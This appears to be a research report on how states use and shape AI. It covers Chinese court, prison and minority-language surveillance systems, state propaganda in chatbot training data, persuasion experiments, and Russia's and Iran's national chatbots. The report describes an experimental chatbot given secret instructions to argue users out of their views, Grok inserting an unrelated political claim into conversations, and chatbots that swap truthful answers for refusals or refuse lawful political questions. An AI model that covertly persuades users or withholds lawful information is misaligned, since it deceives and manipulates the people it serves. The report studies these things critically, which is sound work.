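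In 2022 the Supreme People's Court instructed every court to develop an AI system by 2025, while promising that AI would never make rulings. Shenzhen's courts have come closest to testing that promise. Their system drafts judgments from key information that the judge has confirmed, and it flags doubtful matters. The courts first used it for civil and commercial suits and want to extend it to every type of case. The judge still decides, at least formally, but signing a finished draft is quicker than writing a different one.

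Brazilian courts have developed or introduced more than 140 AI programs to deal with a similar backlog, and the UAE is reportedly testing AI analysis of simple cases. But in China the defence is unusually weak. Courts there acquitted only 418 people in 2024, so AI can hardly produce more convictions. Software can still affect whom the police hold before trial, which cases prosecutors drop and how long people spend in prison.

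### Prisons

State media counted more than 100 "smart prisons" by August 2023. At Yancheng Prison, which holds high-profile inmates, the South China Morning Post reported in 2019 that a new system would track every prisoner around the clock and write a daily report on each. Language models are a recent addition, and the evidence for them varies a good deal:

| Place or company | What the system does | Proof | Grade |
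| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fujian's prison bureau | Uses DeepSeek to build profiles of prisoners from their communications, family background and risk reports | The bureau's statement, March 2025 | Third, but self-reported |
| A drug rehabilitation centre in Wuhan | Uses DeepSeek to follow inmates' moods and warn staff about changes | The centre's own account | Third, but self-reported |
| Tipsoft, a software company | Scores prisoners for danger and "viciousness" (not necessarily with a language model) | An advertisement | Below second, as it shows no sale |

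An inmate can't refuse to take part, and outsiders can't easily see what happens to someone with a bad score. A warning might lead to a visit from a psychologist or to harsher treatment for someone who only looked angry. Facial expressions don't reliably show what someone feels or is about to do. The prisons have published no figures on how often the systems are wrong or whether they reduce violence or reoffending.

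### Monitoring Uyghur and Tibetan

A national laboratory at Minzu University of China in Beijing, which the education ministry set up in 2023, develops language models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. According to its website, the research should lead to a platform for "public-opinion prevention and control". The platform would collect posts, including pictures and video, identify their subject and mood, and warn officials early about sensitive topics.

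The website states the purpose unusually openly, but it describes a system the laboratory intends to build. Ryan and colleagues say the government is already testing some systems of this kind, though most of the detail they give comes from research plans, grants and tenders. In September 2025, for instance, China Mobile's branch in Tibet advertised for a contractor to move a Tibetan language model onto Huawei servers, which suggests that the model existed but not what it was for.

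None of this evidence reaches the second grade, and it may never do so, because a state laboratory can give its software to the police without selling it. Proof of use would have to come from another source, such as a case file that cites a model's interpretation of a Tibetan post. Companies still advertise for people who can review content in Uyghur and Tibetan. A model that processed these languages well would let officials monitor far more speech with less help from Uyghurs and Tibetans.

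The same research has uses that speakers of these languages would welcome. A government translation bureau released speech software for seven minority languages in 2019 and 2020, and the border city of Khorgos uses DeepSeek to answer questions in Uyghur and Kazakh about public services. This could be very useful to a farmer who speaks little Mandarin, but the system can also record his questions.

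The laboratory wants to apply its monitoring to countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, as well as to minority regions at home. More than a million Uyghur speakers live in Central Asia and Turkey. If the plan succeeds, China would monitor what people in those countries write.

A law on "ethnic unity", which took effect in the summer of 2026, gives officials more speech to police. It forbids parents to teach their children ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, argue that only AI could supply the labour to enforce such a broad law, and infer that the state will have adapted its surveillance systems to do so. The inference is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that the state has done this. The law also makes Mandarin the basic language of instruction in schools. As children write more in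 Mandarin, the police will be able to use ordinary Chinese-language models to read more of what they post.

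## State propaganda in the training data of foreign models

A government may not need its own model to influence what AI tells its citizens. American developers train chatbots on web text, and a state that controls its press also shapes much of what appears online in its language. ChatGPT, for example, learned Chinese partly from pages written under Chinese censorship, even though China's content rules don't bind OpenAI.

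*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) tests this idea in six linked studies. Five are about China and the sixth compares 37 countries. The team looked for "state-coordinated media", meaning news that the state had scripted or selected.

### Party text in an open dataset

The big American developers keep their training data secret, so the first study examined CulturaX, an open dataset built from a huge public archive of web pages. The team compared its 189 million or so Chinese-language documents with two collections of state-coordinated text, one of about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to central government scripts, and one of about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas.

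To detect copying, the researchers split each document into overlapping sequences of five words and measured how many sequences two documents shared. They counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. If each document had 100 different sequences, the two would have to share 20:

20 ÷ √(100 × 100) = 0.2

The threshold is low because web pages also contain advertisements and other clutter. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3. One saw signs of copying in 86 per cent of them and the other in 95 per cent.

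About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese text. Pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia made up only 0.0402 per cent, which gives the study's most quoted figure:

1.64 ÷ 0.0402 ≈ 41

That comparison overstates the state's share because it counts party text wherever somebody copied it, but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site. When the team searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio fell to 12, which is still large.

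Matches were more common in documents about politics. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, between 3 and 24 per cent matched, with the highest rate for meetings of the party's Central Committee. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer could not remove most of this text by excluding a list of state outlets.

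A match shows that a page repeats official wording, not that its author agrees with it. A dissident's page that quotes a communiqué at length to mock it would count as a match. The method also misses criticism that censors deleted or people were afraid to write, and the absence of that criticism may affect a model as much as the official text does.

### Phrases that commercial models remember

Because CulturaX is only a stand-in for the data that OpenAI and Anthropic use, the second study looked for traces of party text in their models. Models sometimes reproduce passages that appeared many times in their training data. The team picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were especially typical of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it completed the phrase almost exactly.

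The models completed between 3 and nearly 10 per cent of the party phrases, and did at least as well on these as on common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. By the team's measure, the party phrases were harder to predict than the ordinary ones, so the repetitiveness of official Chinese probably doesn't explain how the models completed them.

This is good evidence that the companies trained on party text. It doesn't show how much they used, because the team chose phrases that a model was likely to remember. A model that can recite a slogan also may not use it when someone asks about Chinese politics.

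The Nature article mostly tested models from 2023 and 2024. Messing, a co-author, has since repeated several of the tests on 2026 models and found much higher rates of memorisation. Larger models tend to memorise more of everything, so the higher rates needn't mean that developers are using more party text.

### Training a model on party news

The third study is the only one of the six in which the researchers changed what a model learned. They took Llama 2, a fairly small open-weight model from the American company Meta that had been trained on very little Chinese, and trained separate copies on three kinds of Chinese text. The first copy was trained on news that the government had scripted, the second on unscripted articles on similar subjects from state-controlled media, and the third on general web pages from the CulturaX dataset, with the state-coordinated documents removed. The researchers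 then gave every copy the same English-language training in answering questions.

After training on 6,400 scripted news articles, the model's answers to questions in Chinese about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's in almost 80 per cent of comparisons. The effect was weaker with unscripted news and web pages. When asked "Is China an autocracy?", the original model said that it was. After training on 64,000 documents each, the copy trained on web pages gave the same answer, the copy trained on unscripted news described a hybrid system, and the copy trained on scripted news replied that China was a democracy.

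The extra training also affected answers in other languages, most of all in traditional Chinese and Japanese, whose scripts share many characters with simplified Chinese. Party text from the mainland could therefore influence a model's answers to users in Taiwan.

One of the journal's referees objected that commercial developers mix official text with a much larger amount of neutral and hostile material, and that a small model will naturally echo whatever it was just trained on in bulk. Waight and colleagues conceded much of this. They added the party text late in their model's training, when new material tends to have more influence. The experiment shows that scripted news can bias a model, and does so more than other Chinese news, but it can't show how large the bias is in ChatGPT.

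### The same question in Chinese and English

If party text influences commercial models, it should have the most effect when people ask questions in Chinese. In the fourth study, the team put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that readers could not tell which was which. Nine research assistants judged which answer was more favourable to China's government, and they picked the one originally in Chinese 75 per cent of the time. On questions that weren't about China, the figure was 53 per cent, close to chance.

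The researchers then used a language model as the judge, which let them test more models:

| Model | Answer in Chinese more favourable to China |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

Larger models showed the pattern more strongly. Messing also found it in every newer model he tested, so two more years of safety work had not removed it. These percentages count how often the Chinese answer was more favourable, not by how much, so a model could score 88 per cent even if the differences were slight.

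The fifth study repeated the comparison, with the same result, using questions from real people, including 822 about Xi or the party that users had typed into ChatGPT in Chinese. In a wider sample of political requests, half came from people who wanted text for a school essay or a work task, so a slant can reach readers who never use a chatbot. But the users had volunteered their conversations for research and may not be typical. OpenAI and Anthropic don't serve mainland China, so these two studies apply more to Chinese speakers elsewhere than to most people in China.

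The gap between languages may have causes other than state media. People who write in Chinese may view China more favourably than people who write in English, even when no official tells them what to write. The Llama experiment gives this some support, because even general Chinese web pages made the model more favourable to the government. English text is not a neutral standard either, since much of what is written in English about the party comes from its critics. The studies make it likely that the party's text contributes to the gap, but they can't show how much of the gap comes from scripted news, how much from censorship and how much from sincere opinion.

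### Press freedom in 37 countries

The last study looked for the same pattern outside China. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its national language, so that one government's media would dominate the text in that language. They asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the Reporters Without Borders press freedom index.

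In countries where the press was less free, answers in the national language were more favourable to those in power than answers in English. In the freest countries, the answers differed little, or the national-language ones were slightly more critical. Messing reports a correlation of −0.89 for newer models across 38 countries, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* shows the same pattern for GPT-5.5.

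The correlation is strikingly strong, but it doesn't establish the cause. Besides press freedom, Turkmenistan differs from Norway in wealth, in the amount of text online and in how carefully developers test models in its language, and any of these could affect the answers. For example, a model that is weak in Turkmen might produce bland official phrases.

When the researchers asked about the governments of the United States and China instead, the link with press freedom mostly disappeared, which makes it unlikely that the models are simply more flattering in certain languages. The main result held with other measures of media freedom and with Spanish instead of English as the comparison language. With Chinese, it held for most models. These checks make state media a more plausible cause, but they can't exclude every other difference between the countries. Only ten of the 37 countries were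 in the two lowest categories of press freedom, so the result for unfree countries is based on few cases.

None of the five countries at the centre of the debate over national AI (China, Russia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the UAE) is among the 37. Saudi Arabia and the UAE couldn't have qualified, because more than twenty countries share Arabic as an official language. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it produces a lot of text, repeats the same phrases, and works in a language that is scarce in the training data and mostly confined to one country. By that reasoning, foreign chatbots might favour Turkmenistan's ruler even if he made no effort to influence them. Saudi state media would probably have less effect, because Arabic training data also includes the work of Egyptian, Lebanese and Qatari writers, some of whom dislike Mohammed bin Salman.

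Waight and colleagues think the influence so far has been unintentional, but they worry that governments will now pursue it on purpose. State media have an advantage because they can offer their articles free to anyone, including the programs that collect training data, while independent newspapers need subscribers, and some are suing AI companies for using their work.

### How much a chatbot can persuade

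A favourable answer helps a ruler only if it affects what people think or do, and none of the six studies measured whether it does. The best evidence on persuasion comes from Britain and the United States.

Chatbots are very persuasive when people argue with them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale before and after a text conversation, without being told whether their partner was a person or a machine. AI shifted their ratings 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional fundraisers did. In the fourth experiment, AI raised more money for charity than the fundraisers did.

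The AI's advantage seems to come from making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. That would help a propagandist, who can produce false claims faster than anyone can check them.

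But when the team contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Participants were also paid to have these conversations, which typically lasted 14 minutes, whereas ordinary users can leave or change the subject.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for a month before the experiment. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot for the same period, then had one conversation where it openly argued against their view.

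The covert campaign moved support for a hypothetical ballot proposal by 1 percentage point, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader measure of opinion, the covert campaign had a barely detectable effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

The campaign did so little partly because many people never encountered it. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never saw it mentioned. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those who heard it because of the campaign was roughly:

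0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07

A passing remark in a discussion of household bills still had only a fifth of the effect of a sustained argument in the open conversation. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the normal one and were a little less willing to keep using it.

The slant that Waight and colleagues found differs from both of these kinds of influence, because the user has already raised politics and nobody has told the model to change the user's mind. Its effect on any one person is probably small. Repetition over years could increase it, although Velez and colleagues saw no clear sign of growth over eight weeks. People also seldom ask about politics. Only about 6 per cent of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite.

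Applying any of this to an autocracy is risky. A shift of 1 point could decide a close election, but a ruler who doesn't hold real elections gains much less from it. People who have heard official claims since childhood may also respond to them differently, since some will have stopped noticing them and others will have learned to distrust them. A foreign chatbot could avoid that distrust by repeating the state's account without naming the state as its source.

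### What owning the model adds

DeepSeek gives a rough idea of how much more a state can influence a model when the developer has to obey it. In Chinese, DeepSeek's R1 was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99 per cent of the questions Waight and colleagues asked, even though GPT-4o had memorised party text too. Messing compared nine newer models and ranked DeepSeek V4 Pro as the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English. Someone who suspects ChatGPT's answer in Chinese can ask again in English, but switching languages helps much less with DeepSeek. Some of the difference may come from DeepSeek's choice of training data rather than the government's rules.

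State media in the training data can make a model's answers more flattering to the government, but it is a poor way to make the model refuse to answer. The Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested refused most English requests for help with lawful political activity in China, far more than the American models did. For a ruler who fears organised opposition more than private doubts, a refusal to explain how to run a petition may be more useful than a favourable answer about the government. The persuasion experiments don't capture this because they measured changes of opinion, not what people were unable to find out.

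Control over updates matters most in a crisis. If a minister falls from favour on Monday, state media can change its account of him by the evening, but a foreign model may not reflect the new version until its developer retrains it. A chatbot that searches the web could find the new version sooner, along with foreign reports that contradict it. Whoever runs a chatbot can change its instructions within hours, though a clumsy change is obvious. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and xAI acknowledged that a change to its software was responsible. Foreign developers can also retrain a model to remove a propagandist's slant if they discover it.

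Placing propaganda in a foreign company's training data also doesn't let a government learn who asked what, but it could obtain the records of a national chatbot such as Humain Chat. For a security service, those records may be the most valuable thing a national chatbot adds, since a user who asks how to contact an exiled politician reveals an interest that a newspaper could not detect in its readers. People who suspect that the state reads their questions may stop asking them, even if no one is arrested.

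The fourth advantage is the power to exclude rivals. An American who notices that a chatbot is biased can switch to another, and Velez and colleagues see this risk of losing users as a restraint on covert persuasion. The restraint disappears where the state blocks the alternatives. A government without its own chatbot can still block foreign ones, but this deprives students and businesses of a tool they rely on. A decent national model makes the block less disruptive and easier to defend.

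The company that runs a chatbot app can encourage people to talk about politics, which excluding rivals would not do by itself. Five weeks into the American experiment, only a third of the covert group had encountered basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested topics on the home page, and three weeks later 60 per cent had encountered it. A state that ran the only popular chatbot could do this every day without competitors forcing it to stop.

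Hackenburg and colleagues warn that suppliers of persuasive AI could gain power because they decide which positions their models will argue for. A government can hold much of that power without training a model or owning a developer. China has most of it through law and licences. A state company that runs another developer's open-weight model on its own servers can filter the answers, change the instructions and keep the records. Foreign companies can offer part of the same control. If G42 ran a version of ChatGPT for the UAE, G42's control over refusals, updates and records would depend on what OpenAI had agreed to.

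## Russia and Iran: national AI on a restricted internet

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in Russia or Iran, and American export controls bar both countries from buying the best chips. Both countries have therefore already experienced the foreign cut-off that the Gulf states fear. Their governments also restrict the internet, so a national model faces less competition than it would almost anywhere else. Russia has several working models and millions of users. Iran has unveiled a platform, but there is much less evidence that anyone uses it.

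### Sberbank and Yandex

Russia's AI champion is Sberbank, the country's largest bank. The government owns 50 per cent plus one share, and the bank's chief executive, German Gref, is a former economy minister. Sberbank developed the language model GigaChat. In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, Kiselev (2026) describes GigaChat as a niche product, mainly for the state sector.

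Yandex, Russia's main search company and the maker of the assistant Alice, has become a state-aligned developer. It used to have a Dutch parent company and many foreign shareholders. From 2009 Sberbank held a golden share that let it block the sale of a large stake. In 2024 the Dutch parent sold the Russian business for about 475 billion roubles ($5.2 billion) to a group of managers and investors that the government had approved. Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, who had called the invasion of Ukraine barbaric, now runs Nebius, an AI computing company in the Netherlands.

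T-Bank and the mobile operator MTS also build models. Kuteynikov and Popovets (2026) point out in *Russia’s AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* that all four companies depend on state licences, contracts and goodwill. T-Bank's founder, Oleg Tinkov, says the Kremlin forced him to sell his stake in 2022 after he criticised the war. Anyone who invested in a Russian technology company after that had good reason to keep criticism of the war out of its chatbot.

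### The law on sovereign and national models

In June 2025 Russia and Belarus launched a joint plan to develop AI built on "fundamental and traditional values", according to Just Security. The plan was only a statement of intent, but a law that President Putin signed on 26 July 2026 creates a procedure for Russian developers based on much the same idea.

The law covers models with at least 1 billion parameters, which includes some small enough to run on a good laptop. The first draft, published in March, would have regulated the whole field, including the rights of individuals. Legislators dropped most of that in June, along with a category of "trusted" models, according to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026). The final version mainly offers state support to developers of two kinds of model, "sovereign" and "national", under rules that take effect on 1 March 2027.

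An AI model can qualify as "sovereign" or "national" only if the Russian state or a Russian citizen without a second nationality controls more than half the votes in its developer. The model must also run in Russian-owned data centres inside Russia and pass a check for "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". For a sovereign model, a Russian company must have carried out every stage of development and be able to repeat the training. A national model may contain openly licensed foreign components. SecurityLab's *Под суверенную модель подходит «Сбер», под национальную — «Яндекс»* (2026) puts Sberbank in the sovereign category and Yandex in the national one.

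The government has not yet adopted rules for the values check. Kuteynikov and Popovets, citing the newspaper Vedomosti, say the digital ministry is drafting them with the FSB (the domestic security service) and the agency for technical security. Under the proposal, a developer would disclose how its model and filters work, accredited laboratories would question the model and try to get past its safeguards, and the ministry would decide. Officials plan to turn the list of values in a presidential decree into test questions. The list includes patriotism and strong families but also human rights, so the results will depend heavily on who writes the questions.

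This gives the government less control than China's has. A Chinese chatbot can't legally open to the public without approval, whereas a Russian one without sovereign or national status loses state support and perhaps some customers. The government also decided in June not to ban foreign models or force businesses to switch to Russian ones, according to CNews' *Российские власти передумали запрещать иностранные нейросети* (2026). But it can reserve whole sectors for sovereign and national models. Other models already in use in those sectors by March 2027 may remain until September 2032 if their data stay in Russia, according to the Association of European Businesses' *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026).

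Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, expects at least two sovereign models by spring 2027. *Весной 2027 года в России зарегистрируют как минимум две суверенные модели ИИ* (Церковный, 2026) adds that such systems should get priority in education, health care, public administration and critical infrastructure. Schoolchildren and patients may therefore depend on approved models before most businesses do.

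Natalya Kasperskaya, who runs the software company InfoWatch, says the law will cement the monopoly of Sberbank and Yandex and gives citizens almost no protection. She lobbies for the wider software industry, so she isn't neutral, but few smaller companies could meet the conditions on data centres and training. The FSB may also gain, because if the draft rules are adopted, it will have helped design a test that requires developers to disclose their filters.

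### How Russian chatbots answer political questions

In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models about 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often in Russian, and most often about people born in Russia. Many of their refusals were identical, which suggests that a separate filter replaces the model's answer with a stock reply. When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, YandexGPT replied that many websites had information on the topic.

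The models date from late 2024, and some refusals may reflect only a lack of information about the person. Google's Gemini, with its normal safety filters on, also refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. More frequent refusals about a country's own politicians therefore don't prove that a government demanded them.

A later test looked at what Alice says when it does answer. Samokhodskyi, in *I tested Russia's AI*, an opinion piece in the Kyiv Independent, describes asking six chatbots about seven facts of the war in Ukraine. In Russian, Alice endorsed Kremlin claims 86 per cent of the time, for example that the massacre of civilians in Bucha was staged. In English it refused to answer 86 per cent of the time. With seven questions, those figures presumably mean six answers out of seven:

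6 ÷ 7 = 86%

One different answer would have changed the result by 14 points. Samokhodskyi's screen recording is better evidence of a deliberate control. In it, Alice writes that Russian forces were responsible for the crimes in Bucha, then replaces the answer with a refusal a few seconds later. DeepSeek's app sometimes does the same with Chinese topics.

A refusal can also get a Russian company into trouble. In February 2025 former president Dmitry Medvedev attacked Yandex's Alice for not answering a question about Ukrainian monuments to Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader who collaborated with the Nazis. He called its creator "a terrible coward" and hinted that Yandex's managers should become "foreign agents", a legal label for dissidents (RFE/RL, 2025). Samokhodskyi found that Alice repeated the official account in Russian and kept its refusals for foreigners, as we would expect if Yandex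 had responded to this kind of criticism. But the two tests used different questions and different versions of Yandex's software, so they can't show that the company changed its policy.

Yandex's Alice has a real audience, though the evidence for this is third-grade. www1.ru's *Yandex's AI surpassed ChatGPT and DeepSeek in popularity in Russia* (2026) reports that 67 per cent of Russian AI users used Alice in the first quarter of 2026, against 29 per cent for DeepSeek and 7 per cent for ChatGPT. But only one Russian in nine used AI, so Alice's AI service reached roughly one person in 13.

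Russian authorities were repeatedly shutting down mobile internet during those months. Hendrix (2026), in *Freedom House Charts 'Seismic Shifts' on the Global Internet*, reports that during an outage people could still open a "whitelist" of approved sites and Max, a state-backed messaging app that Freedom House says is full of surveillance features. The first official list, from September 2025, included Yandex services, so Alice may have kept working. The usage figures don't separate outage days from ordinary days, and they can't show whether people turned to Alice because they had lost access to the alternatives.

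### Chinese models and scarce chips

Putin has said that Russia is one of only three countries able to develop their own AI models, according to Euronext. Novaya Gazeta Europe, a newspaper in exile, tested the main Russian models and concluded that all except GigaChat were versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Yandex says in its documentation that starting from Qwen cut the training time for Alice's model by an order of magnitude, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026). Sberbank says it trains GigaChat from scratch, on a design modelled on DeepSeek's. GigaChat couldn't solve some fairly basic tasks in Novaya Gazeta's tests, so Russia seems to be giving up some quality for independence.

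Russian businesses often choose Chinese models. On Yandex's cloud platform, Yandex's own models processed 54 per cent of tokens in the first half of 2026, while Qwen processed 21.2 per cent and DeepSeek 13.5 per cent, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026). Some of Yandex's models are derived from Qwen, so the Chinese share is higher than those last two figures combined.

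Still, this dependence is limited, because Beijing cannot take away a copy of Qwen that is already on Yandex's own servers. But if Alibaba stopped publishing new models, or Chinese officials used their new export controls to block their release, Russian developers would be left improving an old version.

Chips are a more immediate problem. Russia's imports of AI-related chips in 2024 were 84 per cent below their level before the full-scale invasion of 2022, according to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling*. That figure misses some shipments through third countries, but smuggling seems to have nearly stopped too. Novaya Gazeta reports that grey-market imports fell from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026. Sberbank relies on stockpiled Western processors and Chinese ones, according to Tom's Hardware, and the first Russian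 alternatives, from the designer Baikal, are due around 2029 or 2030.

In May 2026 Gref said he hoped to run GigaChat on Chinese chips. But Reuters reported that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba are all trying to buy the same Huawei processors. Chinese suppliers put domestic customers first. Russian companies together have $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion to spend on AI hardware, while four American technology companies expected to invest at least $635 billion in 2026. Even if China sold chips to Russia freely, Russia would depend on a Chinese supplier instead of an American one.

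### Asmolov's argument about "AI sovereignty"

Russia may gain more from the idea of sovereign AI than from its own AI models. In *The rise of AI sovereignty*, Asmolov (2026) argues that the term is itself an instrument of foreign policy. He draws on reflexive control, a concept from Soviet strategic thought that means shaping how opponents see a situation so that they choose what you want without being pressured.

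Asmolov studied Putin's public statements and found three recurring ideas: AI is a tool of power and domination, Western AI threatens other cultures, and AI makes the state efficient. A government that accepts these ideas will tend to treat AI as a matter of security and survival. It may then give itself Russian-style powers over models and data and pay less attention to rights, even if it has never bought a Russian product or sees Russia as an adversary.

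Asmolov explains how authoritarian ideas could spread into democracies, but the evidence covers only Russia's efforts to spread them. Putin's speeches can't show that officials in Brazil or India changed their plans because of them, and those officials had other reasons to want their own AI. Nvidia was promoting the term "sovereign AI" to sell chips, and Washington's block on Anthropic's models in June 2026 was probably a stronger reason to want it than any Russian speech. Asmolov accepts that poorer countries have legitimate concerns and wants to separate these from authoritarian influence. Researchers might do this by checking whether Russian phrases and legal definitions appear in other countries' laws. Russia's joint plan with Belarus repeats Moscow's language about traditional values, but Belarus depends so heavily on Russia that it needed little persuasion.

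In *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order*, Asmolov (2026) adds that national models could leave countries without shared standards for verifying facts. The Bucha test shows how this could happen. A Russian who asks Alice to check a claim about the massacre gets the Kremlin's version or a refusal, and neither helps her find the evidence.

Sberbank is trying to sell AI based on this idea in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Its first deputy chief executive, Alexander Vedyakhin, admitted that the models would at first be slower than foreign rivals and in some areas less smart. "But it will correspond to traditional values," he said, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet. The Atlantic Council asks who would control the updates, filters and customer data. A buyer could reduce its dependence on Sberbank by downloading GigaChat's open version and running it locally, but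 would probably still need the bank's help to maintain it.

### Iran's platform and the blackouts of 2026

Iran unveiled a prototype of its national AI platform on 15 March 2025, developed with Sharif University of Technology, which several governments have sanctioned. The platform combines processors, language models and applications for different industries. The vice-president for science, Hossein Afshin, spoke of a "war of chips and algorithms". Hamidreza Rabiei, who heads the institute behind the project, said that the platform did not use any foreign platform and would not be affected "if the internet is cut off", according to Biometric Update.

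Such a design is technically simple. If the model, its processors and its users are all on a network inside Iran, users' questions never have to leave the country. Rabiei's statement rules out sending questions to a foreign company's servers, but not running a downloaded foreign model. The processors presumably came from abroad, since Iran doesn't make advanced AI chips.

Funding was also limited. Iran set aside $115.6 million for AI research and development in early 2025, most of it as loans, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran launches AI bid to close massive tech gap*. That August, TV BRICS's *Iran unveils national AI platform to boost tech infrastructure and data security* (2025) described the platform as support for government decisions, so ordinary citizens may never have been its main users.

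Officials planned a test version for September 2025 and the final release for March 2026, according to CISTC's *Iran embarks on AI development with national open-source platform*, from an Iranian government science office. By then, Iran was offline. The authorities had cut the internet for 20 days in January while they killed thousands of people during nationwide protests. They cut it again after the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February, and the first signs of a return came on 26 May. Vesteinsson calls this 88-day shutdown the longest nationwide one that Freedom House's survey has ever recorded. Together the two blackouts covered about three-quarters of the year up to that point:

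(20 + 88) ÷ 146 = 74%

Rabiei's team had designed the platform for exactly this kind of emergency. According to SBS, connections to the global internet fell to about 1 per cent of their pre-war level, while a slow domestic network still carried state news, messaging and a few basic services. OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) reports complaints about poor service and heavy censorship. Neither source mentions the AI platform, and no public account seems to show anyone using it in those months, though a ministry could have used it privately.

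The government did give senior officials SIM cards with access to the global internet. This tiered system, which did not require AI, clearly concentrated power at home by turning a connection most people had taken for granted into a privilege for the state to hand out. The restrictions continued even after May, and Filterwatch's *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026) suggests they may be a new hybrid model of shutdown.

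Iranians' behaviour after the reconnection is a better guide to demand for the platform. In June 2026 Azerbaijan suddenly rose to third place in a world ranking of ChatGPT use, apparently because Iranian traffic was passing through it, according to Digiato's *آذربایجان با انتقال ترافیک اینترنت ایران در رده‌بندی جهانی مصرف ChatGPT سوم* (2026). Gooya News' *اختلال دسترسی ایرانی‌ها به چت‌جی‌پی‌تی* (2026), citing the Iranian news agency Fars, reports that Iran's communications ministry had been helping people get around the American block on ChatGPT, until its method stopped working in October. The ministry would have had little reason to do this if it had a satisfactory national chatbot.

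### What a weak model can do for a ruler

Russia's experience suggests that a chatbot can serve as a censor without being very capable, provided people use it. Reciting the official account of Bucha is easier than writing good software, and a filter can replace answers with refusals regardless of the model's quality. Alice owes some of its audience to American companies that don't serve Russia, as Samokhodskyi complains. Its largest rival, DeepSeek, does little to counter the official account of the war, since it used Kremlin terminology in 29 per cent of its Russian answers in his test.

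Both governments have turned to foreign AI for more demanding state work. In 2024 The Moscow Times reported that Russian models weren't good enough for the Kremlin's disinformation. Bezhan's *Anthropic Disrupts Iran’s Use Of Claude To Spread Propaganda, Spy On Dissidents* reports that Anthropic said in September 2026 it had disrupted Iranian attempts to use its models to spread state propaganda and to spy on ethnic minorities and dissidents. A foreign developer that notices such work can stop it. A capable national model would remove that obstacle, so Iran's rulers have a stronger reason to want one than the platform's modest public record suggests.

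A good national model could also make it cheaper to cut off the internet. A member of Iran's Chamber of Commerce put the direct cost of the blackout at $30 million to $40 million a day, which over 88 days comes to:

88 × $30–40 million = $2.6–3.5 billion

He thought indirect losses were probably twice as large. The communications minister says about 10 million Iranians have jobs that depend on the internet. A domestic chatbot that could write code and translate documents would let some of them keep working through the next shutdown, which would make it easier for the government to order one. It wouldn't bring back foreign customers or video calls with relatives abroad, and a chatbot as weak as Iran's appears to be would reduce the losses very little.

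## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The last column of this table gives the grade of evidence: control of the company (1), sale of a tool (2), use (3) and measured effect (4).

| Country and company | Who owns or steers it | Who chairs it | Foreign suppliers that could cut it off | Control at home, with the best evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UAE: G42 | Sheikh Tahnoon controls it; Mubadala, Silver Lake and Microsoft bought minority stakes | Tahnoon, the ruler's brother and national security adviser | Nvidia and Microsoft, on Washington's orders | Surveillance: 3 (ToTok, disputed). Checks on media before publication: 2. Money for the ruling family: 1 |
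| Saudi Arabia: Humain | PIF 51%, Aramco 49% | Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman | Nvidia and other American chip designers, on Washington's orders | Chatbot that avoids politics: 2. Power over chips and contracts: 1 |
| China: DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and others | Mostly private shareholders, whom the party steers | Mostly founders and private executives | Nvidia, for training new models | Police facial recognition: 4. Chatbot censorship: 3. Court software: 3 |
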